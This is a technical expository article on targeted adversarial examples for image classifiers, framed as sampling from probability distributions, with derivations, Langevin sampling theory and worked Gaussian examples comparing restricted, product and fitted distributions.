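# Targeted adversarial examples as a probability distribution: definition, sampling and comparison

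## Background: classifiers, targeted adversarial examples and probability densities

A targeted adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered so that a trained classifier gives it a wrong class chosen in advance. A person looking at the altered image still recognises the original thing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs by about 0.0065 per pixel on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled the pictures "ostrich". Random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read handwritten digits still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

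Most methods use optimisation to find a single targeted adversarial example. The alternative is to define a probability distribution over all such examples and draw samples from it. Both approaches start from a classifier's scores.

### Classifiers and their scores

An image with n pixel values is a point x in a box with n dimensions, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784. The classifier turns x into one real number per class. These numbers are the logits, z_1 to z_K, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer, C(x). The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

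σ(z)_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

People usually read σ(z)_k as the probability of class k, though it need not match how often the classifier is right. The cross-entropy loss for class k is −log σ(z)_k, which is close to zero when σ(z)_k is close to 1 and grows without limit as σ(z)_k approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy of the correct class over many labelled examples, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input x.

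### Threat models

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class y_tar, which the attacker chose beforehand, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard the untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to targeting each wrong class in turn and keeping the adversarial example closest to the original input.

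Traditionally, an attacker must keep x within a set distance of the original image x_ori, measured by a norm. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Raising each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ change of 0.1 and an L2 change of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a change of 1 in both norms. The size of the change an attacker needs depends heavily on the target class. Against an MNIST classifier, one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 change of 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a class picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest.

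No norm captures what people see as similar. Shifting a digit two pixels sideways doesn't change how people read it, yet the L2 distance is large. Unrestricted attacks therefore drop the norm limit and allow warps, colour changes or added texture, as long as the image keeps its meaning. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) treat such attacks as sampling from a distribution in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*. They note that an earlier paper used "unrestricted" for attacks that start from a class rather than an original image.

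Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query it, and gray-box when it lies in between. White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each one. Without such access, an attacker can build examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier, and also the surrogate when its samples are tried on other models. Transfer is success on a model that was not used to make the sample. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between two digit networks. Examples made against the smaller network raised the error of the larger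 one to 6.6%, and examples made in the other direction raised the error to 20.3%, while random noise of greater size caused no errors on either network. That test counted any wrong label, which is easier to achieve than making a second model output the target.

The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast as a contest between two optimisations. An inner step searches the permitted changes δ for the one that most raises the loss on the correct class, and an outer step adjusts the weights θ to lower that worst loss:

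minimise over θ the average of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

For the inner search they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves the result back inside the limit if it has gone outside, and repeats. The defence lowers accuracy on clean images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, tested a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After normal training, the network classified 93.75% of clean images correctly and none under a PGD attack. After adversarial training with PGD, it classified 82.00% of clean images correctly and 45.80% under attack.

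### The relaxed attack objective

Szegedy and colleagues stated the targeted attack as a constrained problem:

minimise D(x_ori, x) subject to C(x) = y_tar, with every pixel of x between 0 and 1

D is the distance, in their case L2. The trouble lies in the constraint. C(x) jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a penalty that changes smoothly. In the notation that Zhang, Zhang and Wischik later used, the relaxed problem is:

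minimise c1·D(x_ori, x) + c2·f(x, y_tar), with every pixel of x between 0 and 1

Here f is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the target class, and c1 and c2 are positive constants that balance staying close to the original image against fooling the classifier. An untargeted attack uses −f(x, y_ori) instead, which pushes the image away from its true class y_ori. Szegedy and colleagues put their one constant on the distance and searched for the smallest value whose solution reached the target class. This would solve the original problem exactly if the loss were convex, but with neural networks it is not, so the solution is approximate. Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the loss. On MNIST, they found that attacks with a constant below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with a constant above 1 always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary.

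Two choices of f recur. The first is the cross-entropy of the target class:

f_CE(x, y_tar) = −log σ(z)_tar

The second is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, the amount by which the best rival logit exceeds the target's logit, cut off at zero:

f_CW(x, y_tar) = max( max over k ≠ tar of z_k − z_tar, 0 )

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, and a photograph of a cat with logits 4, 2 and 1. The target is dog. The softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so f_CE = −log 0.114 = 2.17. The best rival is cat, so f_CW = 4 − 2 = 2. Suppose the attacker changes the image until the logits are 2.5, 3 and 1. The attack has now succeeded, f_CW is 0 and f_CE is 0.55. If dog's logit rises further to 6, f_CE drops to 0.04 and f_CW stays at 0. Cross-entropy goes on rewarding confidence after the attack has worked; the margin loss stops at the boundary. (Carlini and Wagner's final version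 has a setting that moves the cut-off below zero, for an attacker who wants a confident mistake.)

A low cross-entropy does not guarantee success, either. With logits 1.2, 1.1 and −3, the classifier still answers cat, although f_CE for dog is only 0.75. With logits 1, 1.1 and 1, it answers dog, although f_CE is higher, at 1.03. The margin loss is never lower for a failure than for a success, because it is zero only when no rival has a higher logit than the target.

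Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses. With random targets on MNIST, and the method they adopted for keeping pixels in range, cross-entropy succeeded every time but needed about a quarter more distortion than the margin loss (an average L2 change of 4.35, against 3.47). Three of the other losses failed in about half of the cases, so these results don't seem to support Carlini and Wagner's description of cross-entropy as the worst.

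### Densities, energies and scores

A probability density assigns to each point x a number p(x) that is never negative, and its total over all points is one. Often it is easy to write down a function with the right shape and hard to make the total come out right. Such a function is an unnormalised density. The usual way to write one starts from an energy E(x), any real-valued function that is low where the density should be high:

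p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Z is the normalising constant. Three points with energies 0, 1 and 3 have unnormalised weights 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which sum to Z = 1.418 and give probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Adding 10 to every energy changes Z but not the probabilities. For images, the sum has too many terms to compute, since an MNIST digit has 10^784 possible values even with only ten grey levels per pixel. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, explain that leaving Z unknown allows energy-based models to take many forms but also makes them hard to train.

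We can compute the ratio p(x)/p(x′) and the score without knowing Z. *Moment Matching Denoising Gibbs Sampling* (2023) defines the score in the standard way, as the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z does not depend on x, the score is the negative gradient of the energy, so it points towards higher probability. If the energy is c1 times the squared L2 distance from x_ori, the score is −2·c1·(x − x_ori), which points back to the original image and gets longer with distance.

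If the whole relaxed objective is the energy, the density is proportional to exp(−c1·D − c2·f), the product of a factor for closeness and a factor for the classifier. Its highest point is the solution of the relaxed problem. That solution depends only on the ratio of c2 to c1, since doubling both constants does not move the minimum. The density also depends on their overall size. Doubling both squares every unnormalised weight, so a point that was 10 times as probable as another becomes 100 times as probable. An attacker who wants a distribution therefore has to choose how much probability to leave on second-best points, which the optimisation problem does not require.

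To say how far apart two densities lie, the literature uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

KL(p ‖ q) is the average, over samples from p, of how much more probable p makes the sample than q does, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. The order of p and q matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Let p give two outcomes probability 0.5 each, and let q give them 0.99 and 0.01. Then KL(p ‖ q) is 1.61 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.64. If q gave the second outcome no probability, KL(p ‖ q) would be infinite, while KL(q ‖ p) would be 0.69. KL(p ‖ q) grows large when q gives little probability to places where p has mass, while KL(q ‖ p) is much less affected. This difference matters when one density is concentrated around a single photograph and the other spreads over everything that a classifier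 takes for the target class. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) uses both directions, one for a theorem and the other for measurements.

A diffusion model learns a density over images from examples. *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds Gaussian noise to a training image x_0 in many small steps, x_t = √(1−β_t)·x_{t−1} + √β_t·ε_t, where ε_t is fresh noise and β_t typically rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. After a thousand steps, less than a hundredth of the image's original amplitude is left, and the result is practically pure noise. A neural network then learns to undo the process one step at a time, in practice by estimating the noise in a noisy image. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network's steps in reverse order, adding a little fresh noise along the way. The noise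 estimate is, up to a known factor, the negative score of the noisy images, so a trained diffusion model supplies scores for a density that has no known formula.

### One point or many

Solving the relaxed problem gives one point. When Szegedy and colleagues first stated the problem, they noted that its solution might not be unique, and they picked one arbitrarily. Mądry and colleagues later ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the permitted L∞ range around each of several test images. The end points had very similar losses, but they were about as far apart as random points in that range, in directions nearly at right angles. This is good evidence that strong adversarial examples are numerous and widely scattered around a single image. However, these were untargeted attacks under a norm limit, and how often restarts reach a given end point depends on the slopes leading to it,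 so the end points do not follow a distribution that anyone chose. A probability distribution over targeted adversarial examples would instead cover all the good points and give each a chosen weight.

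## What it means to speak of a distribution of adversarial examples

Papers use the phrase "distribution of adversarial examples" for three different objects. All three combine the classifier with a distance distribution p_dis, which gives high density to inputs close to the original image. Only one of them guarantees that the classifier assigns the target class to every sample.

### Three meanings

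The restricted distribution keeps the inputs that the classifier really assigns to the target class and drops the rest:

p_res(x) = p_dis(x) / P if C(x) = y_tar, and 0 otherwise

P is the probability that a random draw from p_dis is classified as the target class. Every sample from the adversarial distribution succeeds by construction, and the successful examples keep the relative weights they had under p_dis. This fits the usual definition of a targeted adversarial example, which requires success.

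The adversarial distribution p_adv, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, multiplies two densities:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x), with p_vic(x) ∝ exp(−c2·f(x, y_tar)) and p_dis(x) ∝ exp(−c1·D(x_ori, x))

The sign ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the total one". The victim distribution p_vic gives high density to inputs with a low loss on the target class. Inputs that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class get lower density, but rarely zero, so the classifier may not assign a sample from p_adv to the target class.

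A fitted distribution belongs to a family with adjustable parameters, such as the centre and width of a Gaussian. The attacker tunes the parameters until most samples succeed. The choice of family affects how close the result comes to either of the other distributions.

The usual vocabulary does not keep these meanings separate. The 2023 paper presents adversarial examples as samples from the product, and in their 2025 paper on concepts Zhang and colleagues describe sampling from the "overlap" of the two factors. "Overlap" suggests a region where both conditions hold, which would be the restricted distribution. The product, however, is positive wherever both factors are positive, including at failures. The 2023 paper shows a batch of altered digits with "1" as the target, some of which fail. In its appendix, Zhang and colleagues say that sampling from p_adv does not guarantee success. They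 discard the failures, which is why their method has a 100% success rate on MNIST against the classifier it attacks.

Discarding the failures leaves p_adv conditioned on success, and whether this equals the restricted distribution depends on the loss. The margin loss is zero at every success, so exp(−c2·f) is 1 there and the kept samples have the same relative weights as under p_dis. Cross-entropy varies among the successes, so it favours inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues used the margin loss on MNIST, so with a perfect sampler, discarding failures would have given them the restricted distribution at any guidance strength. They then picked the best-looking of the remaining samples, which changes the distribution again.

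The three objects are more closely related than they look, because each is a way of moving p_dis as little as possible. Among all distributions whose samples always succeed, the restricted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from p_dis, and that divergence is −log P. For p_adv, set c1 to 1 and write c for c2, the guidance strength. Any distribution q then satisfies

KL(q ‖ p_adv) = c·E_q[f] + KL(q ‖ p_dis) + log Z

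where E_q[f] is the average loss under q, and Z, the average of exp(−c·f) under p_dis, does not depend on q. The left side is zero when q is p_adv and positive otherwise. So p_adv is the distribution that minimises the average loss, weighted by c, plus the divergence from p_dis. An attacker who minimises the same sum within a family of Gaussians gets a fitted distribution.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, arrived at the same form from the defender's side. They let the adversary choose a distribution on a ball around each training image, rather than the single worst input that adversarial training looks for, and penalized departures from the uniform distribution. When the penalty is η times the KL divergence, the adversary's best density is proportional to exp(f/η), where f is now the loss on the correct class. This is an untargeted p_adv with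 a uniform distance distribution and c = 1/η. Another penalty is zero while the density is at most 1/α times the uniform density, and infinite otherwise. The best density is then uniform over the fraction α of the ball where the loss is highest, which is a restricted distribution with a threshold on the loss in place of the condition on the label. The penalty for departing from p_dis thus determines whether the result is a restriction or a product.

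### Deriving the product from the relaxed attack

Zhang and colleagues did not pick the product form arbitrarily. They started from the relaxed attack objective, L(x) = c1·D(x_ori, x) + c2·f(x, y_tar), and minimised it with Langevin updates, which are gradient descent with added noise:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − (ε²/2)·∇L(x_t) + ε·z_t )

Here z_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel, and Π clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Because of the noise, x never settles on one image, but its distribution settles after many steps.

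The one-dimensional case shows which distribution that is. When ε is small, the gradient term moves probability toward lower L at a rate of −(ε²/2)·L′(x)·p(x), and the noise moves it from higher to lower density at a rate of −(ε²/2)·p′(x). The distribution stops changing when these two flows cancel, which gives p′(x)/p(x) = −L′(x) and so p(x) ∝ exp(−L(x)). Because L is a sum, this density is proportional to the product of p_dis and p_vic.

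Their Theorem 1 states that samples from p_adv have the same distribution as the output of Langevin updates run on the relaxed objective and confined to the pixel range.

The theorem makes the product a natural object to study, but it applies only to the output of one algorithm, so the phrase "adversarial examples are samples from p_adv" is too broad. An attacker who solves the same problem with projected gradient descent, or with L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used, gets points that follow some other distribution. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the classifier assigns a sample to the target class, because the relaxed objective replaces the requirement C(x) = y_tar with a penalty.

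For p_vic to be a density, exp(−c2·f) must have a finite integral. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does for the untargeted version in their 2026 paper on adversarial training. A continuous loss is bounded on the closed pixel box, so the integral of its exponential over the box is positive and finite. The same argument works for a targeted loss.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

The noise has to match the step size. If the step is ε²/2 but the noise has standard deviation s instead of ε, balancing the two flows again gives a density proportional to exp(−(ε²/s²)·L). Halving the standard deviation from ε to ε/2 therefore has the same effect as multiplying both constants by four, so the samples come from a sharper distribution than the intended one.

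This may explain an odd result in the 2023 paper. The batch of digits described above used c1 = 0.001 and c2 = 0.01, with the L2 norm as the distance. Two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart in that norm, so p_dis varies by less than 3% over the box. The victim factor shrinks by a factor of e only for every 100 units of cross-entropy. Exact samples from this density would look almost like static, yet Zhang and colleagues report traces of both the original digit and the target. The sampler therefore seems not to have reached this density. Too little noise would explain that, as would too few steps from a start near the original.

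For convergence, the proof relies on Lamperski (2020), in *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning*. His theorem requires a closed, bounded and convex set, which the pixel box is. It also requires a gradient that never changes faster than a fixed rate ℓ. Networks built from piecewise linear units break this condition at their kinks, and so do the margin loss and the plain L2 norm, whose gradient jumps at x_ori. With step size η = ε²/2, the distance between the distribution after k steps and the target is at most

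A·exp(−η·a·k) + B·(η·log k)^(1/4)

The first term shrinks as the run gets longer but the second doesn't, so with a fixed step size the error bound never reaches zero. Smaller steps reduce this remaining error, and for a run of T steps with a well-chosen step size, the total error falls roughly as T^(−1/4).

The theorem's weakness is its constants A, B and a. Except in an easy regime of nearly flat objectives, Lamperski's bound on A and B grows exponentially with ℓ times the squared diameter of the set. For MNIST the squared diameter is 784. Even if L were only the squared L2 distance with c1 = 1, for which ℓ is 2, the exponential factor would be e^1176, or more than 10^510. The bound has to cover the worst non-convex objectives, and a squared distance is in fact easy to sample from. Still, the theorem gives no useful assurance for any running time that is feasible for an attacker. It identifies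 the distribution that the updates approach, but it doesn't establish whether a given run has reached it.

### Bayes' rule

When f is the cross-entropy of the target, exp(−f) is simply the softmax probability of the target class, p(y_tar | x). With c = 1 the adversarial distribution becomes

p_adv(x) = p_dis(x) · p(y_tar | x) / p(y_tar)

This is Bayes' rule, with the distance distribution as the prior, the classifier's probability for y_tar as the likelihood, and p_adv as the posterior over images given the label y_tar. The denominator p(y_tar) is the average probability that the classifier assigns to y_tar over images drawn from p_dis.

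The formula also implies that we can sample exactly from p_adv by drawing an image from p_dis, sampling a label from the classifier's softmax probabilities for that image, and keeping the image if the label is the target. If the classifier gives the target a probability of only 1%, the image is kept one time in a hundred, even though the classifier's predicted class is different.

Among the kept images, those with a low target probability can outnumber the successes. Suppose 99% of draws from p_dis have a target probability of 0.01 and the remaining 1% have a target probability of 0.9. A draw is then of the first kind and kept with probability 0.0099, and of the second kind and kept with probability 0.0090, so 52% of the samples from p_adv fail. Setting c = 2 is equivalent to drawing two labels independently and keeping the image only if both are the target, which reduces the failures to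 1.2%. In general, the likelihood is raised to the power c. For any c other than 1, the result is a tempered version of the posterior, not the posterior itself.

Even at c = 1, the distribution is a posterior only under the assumptions that images are drawn from p_dis and that the classifier's softmax output is the true probability of each label. It describes images near the original that this classifier would label as the target, which need not look like the target to a person. The margin loss does not allow this interpretation, because exp(−f_CW) is 1 for the top class and positive for the others. The values therefore sum to more than one across classes and cannot be label probabilities.

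### A Gaussian example

Let x be a position on a line, with the original image at 0. Take p_dis = N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let the loss be f(x) = −x, and count an attack as successful when x exceeds 3. Then

exp(−x²/2) · exp(c·x) = exp(c²/2) · exp(−(x − c)²/2)

so p_adv is N(c, 1). (On an infinite line exp(c·x) has an infinite total, so p_vic alone is not a density here, though the product is.) Raising the guidance strength slides the bell curve to the right without changing its width. The chance of success is the area of N(c, 1) beyond 3.

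For comparison, the last column of the table uses a margin-style loss, max(3 − x, 0), which stops falling at the point of success.

| Guidance strength c | Success rate, loss −x | Mean of the successful samples, loss −x | Success rate, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135% | 3.28 | 0.135% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 3.53 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.80 | 19.6% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 5.06 | 42.0% |

The restricted distribution is N(0, 1) cut off below 3. Its mean is 3.28, half of its samples lie between 3 and 3.21, and only 2.3% lie beyond 4. At c = 5 the product fails on only 2.3% of its samples, but 84% of them lie beyond 4. Its centre, x = 5, is about 1,200 times less probable under p_dis than x = 3.28. So the product reaches a high success rate by going further from the original than success requires. Discarding the failures doesn't correct this, because the remaining samples still have a mean of 5.06.

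With the margin loss, the successful samples have a mean of 3.28 at every c, but the success rate rises much more slowly than with the loss −x. It reaches 84% at c = 20 and 97% at c = 100. As c grows without limit, p_adv with a margin loss approaches the restricted distribution, whereas with the loss −x it keeps moving toward larger x.

The three meanings can be compared by their KL divergence from p_dis. The restricted distribution has a divergence of −log 0.00135 = 6.61. The product N(c, 1) has a divergence of c²/2, which is 12.5 at c = 5. At c = 3.64, where its divergence matches that of the restricted distribution, it succeeds only 74% of the time. A fitted Gaussian with an adjustable width does better than the product. Among such Gaussians with a 95% success rate, the one with the lowest divergence, 6.66, has a mean of 3.29 and a standard deviation of 0.18. This case is easy to fit because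 the successes are concentrated in a single narrow region next to the boundary.

A point attack with the same two terms minimises x²/2 − c·x, which gives x = c. In this example, the search over constants that Szegedy and colleagues used would stop just above c = 3, where the point attack always succeeds. Sampling with the same constant would fail in about half of the draws, so a constant tuned for a point attack is too small for sampling, at least when the samples are as spread out as these.

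The example also shows why Theorem 1 requires convergence. When the Langevin updates start at x = 0 with ε = 0.1 and c = 5, the success rate is 57% after 200 steps and 97.5% after 1,000. With a coarser ε = 1, the updates settle quickly, but on a bell curve with variance 1.33 instead of 1, and the success rate stays at 95.8%.

### The point attack as a limit

Multiplying both c1 and c2 by k leaves the minimiser unchanged but sharpens the density, which becomes proportional to exp(−k·L). A point whose objective is 0.1 above the minimum is about 10% less probable than the minimiser at k = 1, and about 22,000 times less probable at k = 100. As k grows, the distribution concentrates at the minimiser, and sampling approaches a point attack.

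In the Gaussian example the density becomes N(c, 1/k), so the bell narrows around c. With c = 3.2 the success rate rises from 58% at k = 1 to 97.7% at k = 100. With c = 2.8 it falls from 42% to 2.3%. In the limit, the attack succeeds only if the minimiser does. Raising c2 alone moves the bell without changing its width, so an attacker who raises the guidance strength to succeed more often is not approaching the point attack with the original constants.

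Wang and colleagues plotted the same effect for a more irregular loss, which they defined with a small neural network on the interval from −5 to 5. This loss has many local maxima, and its worst case is near x = 5. The density was nearly uniform at large η and concentrated around the worst case as η shrank.

For images, k must be large before samples come close to the minimum of L. If L is quadratic in n pixels, the average sample has an objective n/(2k) above the minimum. On MNIST, this gap is 392 at k = 1 and falls to 0.39 only at k = 1,000. Lamperski proved a similar bound for general non-convex objectives, where the gap for an exact sampler is at most n·log(c5·k)/k for some constant c5 and k ≥ 1. At moderate k, a typical sample therefore looks quite different from the distribution's most probable image.

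If several points tie for the global minimum, the probability in the limit splits among them, with flatter minima getting larger shares. The limit gives an idealised point attack, because it picks out the global minimum, whereas real point attacks go downhill from the original image and stop in whichever local minimum they reach. Turning the Langevin noise down to zero all at once gives that kind of descent.

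### A target region with no probability

The distance distribution may give the target class no probability at all. One example is N(0, 1) truncated to the range from −2 to 2, with success still beyond 3. The restricted distribution is then undefined, because its formula divides by P = 0. The product is still a valid distribution, but all of its samples fail. At c = 5 they concentrate near 2, with a mean of 1.72, and a higher c only moves them closer to 2.

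p_adv reweights p_dis. Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the untargeted version as a family of tilted densities, proportional to p_dis·exp(t·f), which runs from p_dis at t = 0 to p_adv at t = c2. The factor multiplying p_dis is always positive and finite, so tilting cannot put probability where p_dis has none. It also cannot remove all the failures, as long as the loss on them is finite. A fitted distribution behaves differently. If its family can put probability outside the permitted range, tuning will move it there, and it will succeed on inputs that no longer count as close. If the family can't, the tuning never reaches its goal.

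The target class has exactly zero probability mainly when the distance distribution p_dis has a hard edge, as a norm limit does. If p_dis is positive over the whole box and the classifier is continuous, the target class has some probability unless the classifier never outputs it for any image. This is because any image that the classifier places strictly in the target class has a neighbourhood of other images in the same class.

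A very small probability of success is far more common than a probability of zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely finds, so samples alone make it hard to tell such a pocket from no pocket at all. In the Gaussian example, where P is 0.135%, 1,000 draws from p_dis contain no success 26% of the time. The product hides the difference too, because normalising it always yields a distribution, however little the factors overlap. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports that when p_dis surrounds a single photograph, samples that fool the classifier tend to lose the photograph's meaning, so a working sampler is not evidence that good adversarial examples exist.

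### Two regions of very different size

Suppose the target class occupies two separate regions near the original. Region A has probability 0.001 under p_dis, and the classifier is only moderately confident there, with a cross-entropy of 0.5. Region B has probability 0.000001, and the classifier is almost certain there, with a cross-entropy of 0.01.

The restricted distribution depends only on size, so about one sample in 1,000 comes from B. The product with cross-entropy also depends on the classifier's confidence, and the ratio of A to B is 1,000·exp(−0.49·c). Region B gets 1.1% of the successful samples at c = 5, 12% at c = 10 and 95% at c = 20. The two regions get equal shares at c = 14.1. A seemingly minor change in guidance strength can thus move nearly all the samples from one kind of adversarial example to another. With the margin loss, both regions have a loss of zero, so the ratio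 stays at 1,000 to 1 for every c.

Which weighting is right depends on what the samples are for. Someone who wants to know how a random perturbation goes wrong, when it does, needs the restricted distribution, because its weights are real frequencies under p_dis. An attacker who hopes the samples will also fool other classifiers may prefer B's confident inputs, and can get them by raising c. An attacker who wants only the closest example cares about neither ratio, because in the point limit all the probability goes to the region containing the minimiser, even if that region is a millionth the size of the other.

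A Langevin run that starts near A must cross the high-loss stretch between the regions to reach B. If the crossing takes longer than the run, the share of samples from each region depends mostly on where the runs began, not on p_adv. The exponential constants in Lamperski's bound allow for this kind of delay. A single fitted Gaussian has a related problem, because it must either cover only one region or stretch over both and place some samples in the gap.

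## The two factors: what the classifier prefers and what counts as close

The adversarial distribution multiplies two factors, the victim distribution p_vic and the distance distribution p_dis. The attacker can choose the loss f and the guidance strength c in p_vic, but the rest depends on what the classifier has learned. The attacker also chooses p_dis, which researchers have built from norms, warped copies of an image and generative models.

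### The victim distribution on the pixel box

Written out as a density, the victim distribution is

p_vic(x) = exp(−c·f(x, y_tar)) / Z_vic, where Z_vic = ∫ exp(−c·f(x, y_tar)) dx over the pixel box

The loss is continuous, so it is bounded on the closed box of allowed pixel values. Z_vic is therefore finite, and p_vic is a proper density. If pixels could take any real value, a linear classifier would output the target over a region of infinite volume where exp(−c·f) stays near 1, and Z_vic would be infinite.

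Because the box has volume 1, Z_vic is also the average of exp(−c·f) over images of uniform random static. Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the untargeted version as the total volume of the model's vulnerability. At moderate c, Z_vic mostly reflects the values of f on static, because static fills nearly all of the box.

### Blurred digits and clear digits

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues sampled from p_vic alone, without an original image, for two MNIST classifiers. Samples from the normally trained classifier were somewhat indistinct digit shapes, while those from the adversarially trained one were clear digits. They concluded that an adversarially trained classifier relies more on the features that make a digit recognizable, which is consistent with it being harder to attack.

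The pictures are good evidence about the classifier's gradients but weaker evidence about p_vic as a density. Let f̄ be the classifier's average loss on static. Then Z_vic is at least exp(−c·f̄), so a region that fills a share v of the box holds at most v·exp(c·f̄) of the samples. The images with every pixel within 0.2 of a given black-and-white digit fill 0.2^784 of the box, or about 10^−548. The regions around 10^100 such digits would together fill at most about 10^−448. If f̄ is 2.3, the loss at a target probability of 10%, c must reach about 450 before digits can make up most of the samples. At a lower c, exact samples would mostly be static. Recognisable digits therefore come either from a very large c or from a Langevin run with too little noise or too few steps to reach p_vic.

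### Classifiers as energy-based models

Why should a classifier's gradients draw digits at all? The usual explanation starts with Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, who reinterpreted the logits of an ordinary classifier as a joint density over images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

Summing over the labels gives p(x) ∝ Σ_k exp(z_k(x)), so the energy of an image is −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)). Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives back the softmax, and fixing the label gives p(x | y) ∝ exp(z_y(x)). The classifier therefore contains an unnormalised model of what images of each class look like. Ordinary training barely constrains this model. For example, adding 5 to every logit of one image leaves its softmax probabilities and cross-entropy unchanged, but makes the image about 148 times as probable under p(x). Grathwohl and colleagues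 trained the joint density directly and got samples that rivalled those of recent generative adversarial networks, then a leading kind of image generator.

*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explained why adversarial training gives some of the same benefit. Fitting p(x, y) to data by maximum likelihood raises the correct logit on training images and lowers logits on images the model generates. Replacing the generated images with training images gives exactly the update used in ordinary cross-entropy training, so a normally trained classifier never gets a correction on images away from the data.

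The inner step of adversarial training produces such images by gradient ascent on the loss for the correct label y, which is log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y. The log-sum-exp term raises p(x), as a Langevin sampler for p(x) would, and the −z_y term moves the image away from its label. The outer step then trains the classifier to label the resulting images correctly. Wang and colleagues call this a biased form of maximum likelihood training. An earlier study, *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), mapped the energy around an image by moving the image in two random directions, and found that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around real data.

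This explains clear samples only in part. The inner step stays close to the training images, but a sampler for p_vic may start from random noise, where the argument does not determine the energy. Wang and colleagues also split the likelihood gradient into two terms, and standard adversarial training uses only one of them. The other would keep the logit for the correct class equal on an image and its perturbed copy.

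### The negative log-sum-exp term

A targeted attack with cross-entropy follows the gradient

∇ log σ(z)_tar = ∇z_tar − ∇ log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The log-sum-exp term now has a negative sign, so the attack lowers p(x) as it raises the target's probability. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why targeted attacks are less powerful and why adversarial training rarely uses them. The negative sign also makes p_vic differ from the classifier's model of the target class. With c = 1, p_vic is proportional to p(y_tar | x), so it favours images for which the target class is more probable than the others, even if p(x) is low.

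Suppose a clear photograph of a dog has logits 8, 10 and 7 for cat, dog and fox, and a grey smear has logits −3, 2 and −4. Under p(x | dog), the photograph is about 3,000 times as probable as the smear. Under p_vic with dog as the target, the smear is 1.17 times as probable as the photograph, because the classifier's probability for dog is 0.991 on the smear and 0.844 on the photograph. This agrees with *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), which places adversarial samples among the high-energy, low-density inputs. That paper uses the same energy interpretation to compare adversarial training with joint energy-based training.

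Dropping the log-sum-exp term gives a sampler for p(x | y_tar). Wang and colleagues found that reversing its sign improved the samples further. An attacker has less reason to remove it. The term's gradient is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities. For the cat photograph with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the whole update is

0.886·∇z_dog − 0.844·∇z_cat − 0.042·∇z_fox

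so the attack adds evidence for the dog and removes evidence for the cat at nearly the same rate. The margin loss has a similar gradient, ∇z_dog − ∇z_cat, until the dog wins and the gradient vanishes.

The classifier determines what the added evidence looks like. If it responds to patterns that people barely see, the image hardly appears to change. If it responds to strokes and outlines, as an adversarially trained digit classifier does, the attack has to draw strokes. Images in the high-density regions of p_vic then look like the target class, those in the high-density regions of p_dis look like the original, and the product mixes the two. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their digits, where traces of the target appeared as a "shadow".

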